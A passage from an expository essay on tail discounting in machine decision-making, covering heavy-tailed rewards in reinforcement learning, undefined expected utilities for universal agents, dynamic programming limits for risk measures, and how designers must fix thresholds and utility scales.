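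The number of samples can also change what a machine is trying to achieve. In *reinforcement learning*, developers train a model by rewarding its better attempts at a task, usually to raise the average reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that gives rare, high rewards extra weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and p(τ) is the chance that an attempt earns more than τ. The average reward is the sum of p(τ) over all levels, as in the layer calculation behind stochastic discounting. The new method maximizes the sum of log p(τ) instead. If the model makes N attempts at each task, a small increase in p(τ) has a weight of

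[1 − (1 − p(τ))ᴺ]/p(τ).

With one attempt, the weight is always 1, as in ordinary training. With 1,000 attempts, it is 2 for a reward level that the model beats half the time and about 952 for one that it beats once in 10,000 attempts. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would give the second level no weight. In one test, models that initially solved a maze in 0.01 percent of attempts learned to solve it when trained with the new method, while methods that maximize average reward failed.

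This is a weak argument against discounting. A developer can make a rare success common through training, and a user can run the finished model many times and keep the best result, but in Pascal's mugging, Pascal can hand over his wallet only once.

### Expected utilities that do not exist

Someone who rejects discounting has a different problem with estimates, because a tiny error in a probability can change an expected utility by any amount. Moving a probability of 1 in a million from a payoff of zero to a payoff of a trillion raises the expected utility by a million. In the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average prize does not converge as more games are played. It is typically around 20 after a million games and around 30 after a billion. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,024 gives the game a value of 10.02, which a machine can estimate from samples.

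Engineers sometimes remove extreme values to estimate a mean more reliably. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) describes an experiment that added noise with occasional huge values to the rewards in a simple driving task. A learner that adjusted its limit on extreme rewards did better than one with a fixed limit or none. The extreme values were only noise, so the learner lost nothing that mattered by cutting them, unlike a discounter who ignores a real jackpot.

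The problem extends beyond strange gambles for an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable rule (one a program could carry out) that fits its data. Theoretical models of a universal artificial agent, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, use probabilities of this kind. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers such an agent that puts a number into an unknown environment and gets another number back. He shows that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untested input is undefined.

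The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities grow:

1. Number all the programs. De Blanc assumes that some computable function gives a positive lower limit for each hypothesis's probability, so the probabilities can't shrink faster than that function.
2. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program numbered up to n gives for the input in question. No computable function keeps up with B, which exceeds every such function infinitely often.
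3. A computable recipe turns the program with that largest output into a hypothesis that fits the agent's data and has a utility of at least B(n) in size.
4. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the utility is therefore larger than 1/p, where p is the hypothesis's probability. Each adds a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility, so the sum never settles.

A bounded utility function always gives a finite sum. For computable utility functions, then, expected utilities exist exactly when the function is bounded.

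In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this, such as considering fewer hypotheses, using a utility function that no program can compute, or letting utility depend on something other than perceptions. The simplest may be to put a limit on utility.

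*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal plan exists. At each step, the agent chooses from finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many percepts. Every continuous utility function on the resulting infinite histories is bounded, so the paper in effect uses de Blanc's simplest solution, bounded utility.

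Tail discounting gives every option a finite value, however large the possible payoffs, because the middle of the distribution contains only finite utilities. The tie-breaker still fails because it uses the expected utilities that don't exist. The machine may also be unable to calculate the middle. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will eventually give an output or run forever, so the machine may never be able to determine that the programs it is still waiting for have a total probability below t.

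### Plans with many steps

Most machines that plan work backwards. They find the best action in each situation at the last step, record how much it is worth, and use those values to choose an action at the step before. This method is called *dynamic programming*. If Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in situation x, then

Q(x, a) = expected reward now + Σ p(x′) · max Q(x′, a′),

where the sum runs over the situations x′ that could come next and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Everything that might happen after x′ enters the formula as a single number, its average.

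Marthe and colleagues prove that, apart from the mean, this procedure can exactly optimize only one other kind of objective that varies continuously with the distribution. This is *exponential utility*,

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)],

where X is the total reward and E stands for the expected value. The reason is that working backwards requires Independence. The best action in one situation must stay the best whatever might have happened in the others. Tail discounting violates this, as Kosonen's example with A, B and C showed. A machine working backwards would pick A over an even chance of losing a million, while the plan with the highest tail-discounted value at the start picks the gamble.

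An agent that maximizes exponential utility with a negative λ also ignores long shots at large prizes, though without a cutoff. With λ = −0.01, a 1 in a million chance of a prize is worth at most about 0.0001, however large the prize. This is closer to Cramer's explanation than to Bernoulli's, because it works by making huge totals almost equally good. But the agent worries more about remote dangers, treating a 1 in a million chance of losing 10,000 as equivalent to losing about 8,618 for certain. Even this objective is hard to learn if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports no earlier work that used dynamic programming to find the best fixed plan in that case.

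An agent could instead reapply tail discounting at every step. This makes backward calculation easy, but it again lets the decorator ignore the danger at each of 1,000 houses. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) likewise points out that applying a fixed risk measure at each step doesn't necessarily optimize any such measure over the whole sequence.

### Adding the running total

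The usual remedy is to have the machine track the total it has collected so far. Whether a further gain of 50 falls in the upper tail depends on that total, so two situations that look the same may call for different actions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the running total the agent's "stock" and credits the technique to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the machine can then choose an action based on its current situation and stock, without remembering everything that has happened.

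Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show how this works with a short calculation. Suppose the machine cares about f(total) for some function f. If the total so far is x and the next step adds c, count

f(x + c) − f(x)

as the reward for that step. Over the whole plan these differences add up to f(final total) − f(0), so the machine can maximize their sum by ordinary dynamic programming.

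The drawback is the number of combinations. With 10,000 situations, 1,000 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 100, the stock can take 100,001 values, which makes about a billion combinations of situation and stock. If rewards can be any real number, the machine has to approximate. Chávez and Li also calculate how many samples are enough if the machine has to learn its model. Up to logarithmic factors, the number grows with

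T⁴ · L²/ε²,

where T is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error and L is the steepest slope of f. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 16. For an objective that averages only the worst share α of results, L is 1/α. Going from the worst tenth to the worst ten-thousandth therefore multiplies this general bound by a million.

Their method covers objectives that one can write as a minimum of expected costs (or a maximum of expected rewards) over some parameter. They show that a machine with such an objective never needs to choose at random. Tail discounting is not in this class, because a tail discounter can gain by tossing a coin. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the machine has two options:

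- The safe option pays 0.9 for certain.
- The risky option pays 1 with probability 0.985 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.015.

The safe option is worth 0.9 and the risky one about −4.1. If the machine tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of the loss is 0.0075. That is below the threshold, so the machine ignores the loss and values the coin toss at about 0.95, more than either option. An expected utility maximizer could never gain by tossing a coin between two options. If the coin selects the risky option, the machine has to carry out a choice that it would reject if it reevaluated the options at that point.

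There is a way to write tail discounting as an ordinary expected value, but it only helps if the machine already knows where the cuts fall. Let a and b be the utilities at the lower and upper cuts. Then

TD(X) = [E(X limited to the range from a to b) − t(a + b)]/(1 − 2t).

For the die bet with a threshold of 1/10, a is 0 and b is 30, so the value is (7 − 3)/0.8 = 5. If a and b are fixed, the machine can use dynamic programming that tracks the running total. But a and b depend on the plan. In the coin example, the right limits for the coin toss are 0.9 and 1, which give the risky option an average of 0.9985 and the safe option 0.9. A machine that maximizes this average therefore takes the risky option every time, which lowers a to −1,000 and makes the plan worth −4.1.

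Another approach replaces the running total with a risk level between 0 and 1, which is easier to divide into a grid. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that a popular version of this method gives wrong answers, although several papers had claimed to prove it correct. In the paper's counterexample, the machine is meant to maximize the average over the worst half of results. It starts in one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. In the first, it can either take nothing or accept a gamble with a 0.6 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.4 chance of losing 50. In the second, it always gets 10.

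If the agent gambles, the worst half of the results averages (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it takes nothing, the worst half averages 0, so 0 is the best possible value. The method gives 4 because it calculates the best action for every way of dividing the bad luck between the two situations before looking for the worst division. A real plan has to fix the action first, and using a finer grid does not remove the error.

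*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to inconsistent requirements on how the method divides risk between situations. It also gives a case in which no single plan based on the current risk level is optimal for every starting level. These results bear on tail discounting because its middle section is the worst 1 − t of outcomes with the worst t removed, so it involves two CVaR averages, one over the worst 1 − t and one over the worst t.

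Hau and colleagues show that risk levels do work for a single quantile, such as the median, and *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) develops a learning method for that objective. But a machine that used only the median would ignore the rest of the distribution.

A machine can plan with cumulative weights if it has enough time. The algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues can take exponentially more time as the problem grows, although it is fast when the machine only has to evaluate a fixed plan. They find that the best plan may require random choices, as in the coin example. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) instead improves a plan by small adjustments, using estimates of how each one would shift the quantiles. This avoids working backwards, but the search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans without being the best overall.

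### Estimates at the end of a search

Few machines can work out the consequences of a plan all the way to its end. They usually look some steps ahead and then estimate the average value of the situation they reach. As the lottery ticket example showed, that average can include an unlikely large payoff that tail discounting would ignore, and the machine can't detect this from the average alone.

A machine could store an approximate distribution for each situation instead of an average. Marthe and colleagues analyse a method that represents each distribution by N equally likely values. For a fixed plan of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their result limits the error in the tail-discounted value to

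H²/[2N(1 − 2t)].

With 70 steps, 1,000 stored values and a small threshold, that is about 2.5 units on a scale from 0 to 70. In a test with those settings, the error in the stored distribution was about half the theoretical limit.

The number of stored values also acts as a threshold. With 1,000 values and outcomes ordered from worst to best, the lowest value represents the 0.0005 quantile. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 5,000 lies below that point, so it disappears from the stored distribution. A machine with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 should count that disaster, and would need more than 5,000 stored values to be sure of recording every danger above its threshold.

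### Who chooses the numbers

Pires and colleagues leave the choice of objective to "the designer", the person who wants the agent to do something and must express that goal as a quantity to maximize. Under tail discounting, the designer must supply at least a utility scale and a threshold.

In practice, developers often limit the scale. The method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues uses rewards between 0 and 1. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) learns rewards from human feedback and assumes that the total never exceeds some number B in size. A chance p of any prize then adds at most p × 2B to a plan's expected value. If B is 1,000, a 1 in a million chance can add no more than 0.002, so an offer like that of Pascal's mugger would have little effect on such a machine, and the threshold makes little difference. The limit has the same drawback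 as Cramer's cap, since the designer might rank outcomes beyond it very differently.

For a rule that measures gains and losses, the designer also has to define "doing nothing". For a self-driving car, it could mean braking, staying in lane at the same speed, or handing control to the passenger. A crash that would have happened anyway under one definition counts as a loss under another, so the choice of definition can reverse the rule's advice, as it did for the random-number prospects.

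Engineers already choose probability thresholds when they build planners that skip improbable branches or keep the chance of failure below a limit. But Peterson, like Bernoulli, sees no reason for any exact limit, and thinks the threshold is vague. A person can leave it vague and judge hard cases as they come up, but a designer has to enter a number, which every copy of the machine will use.
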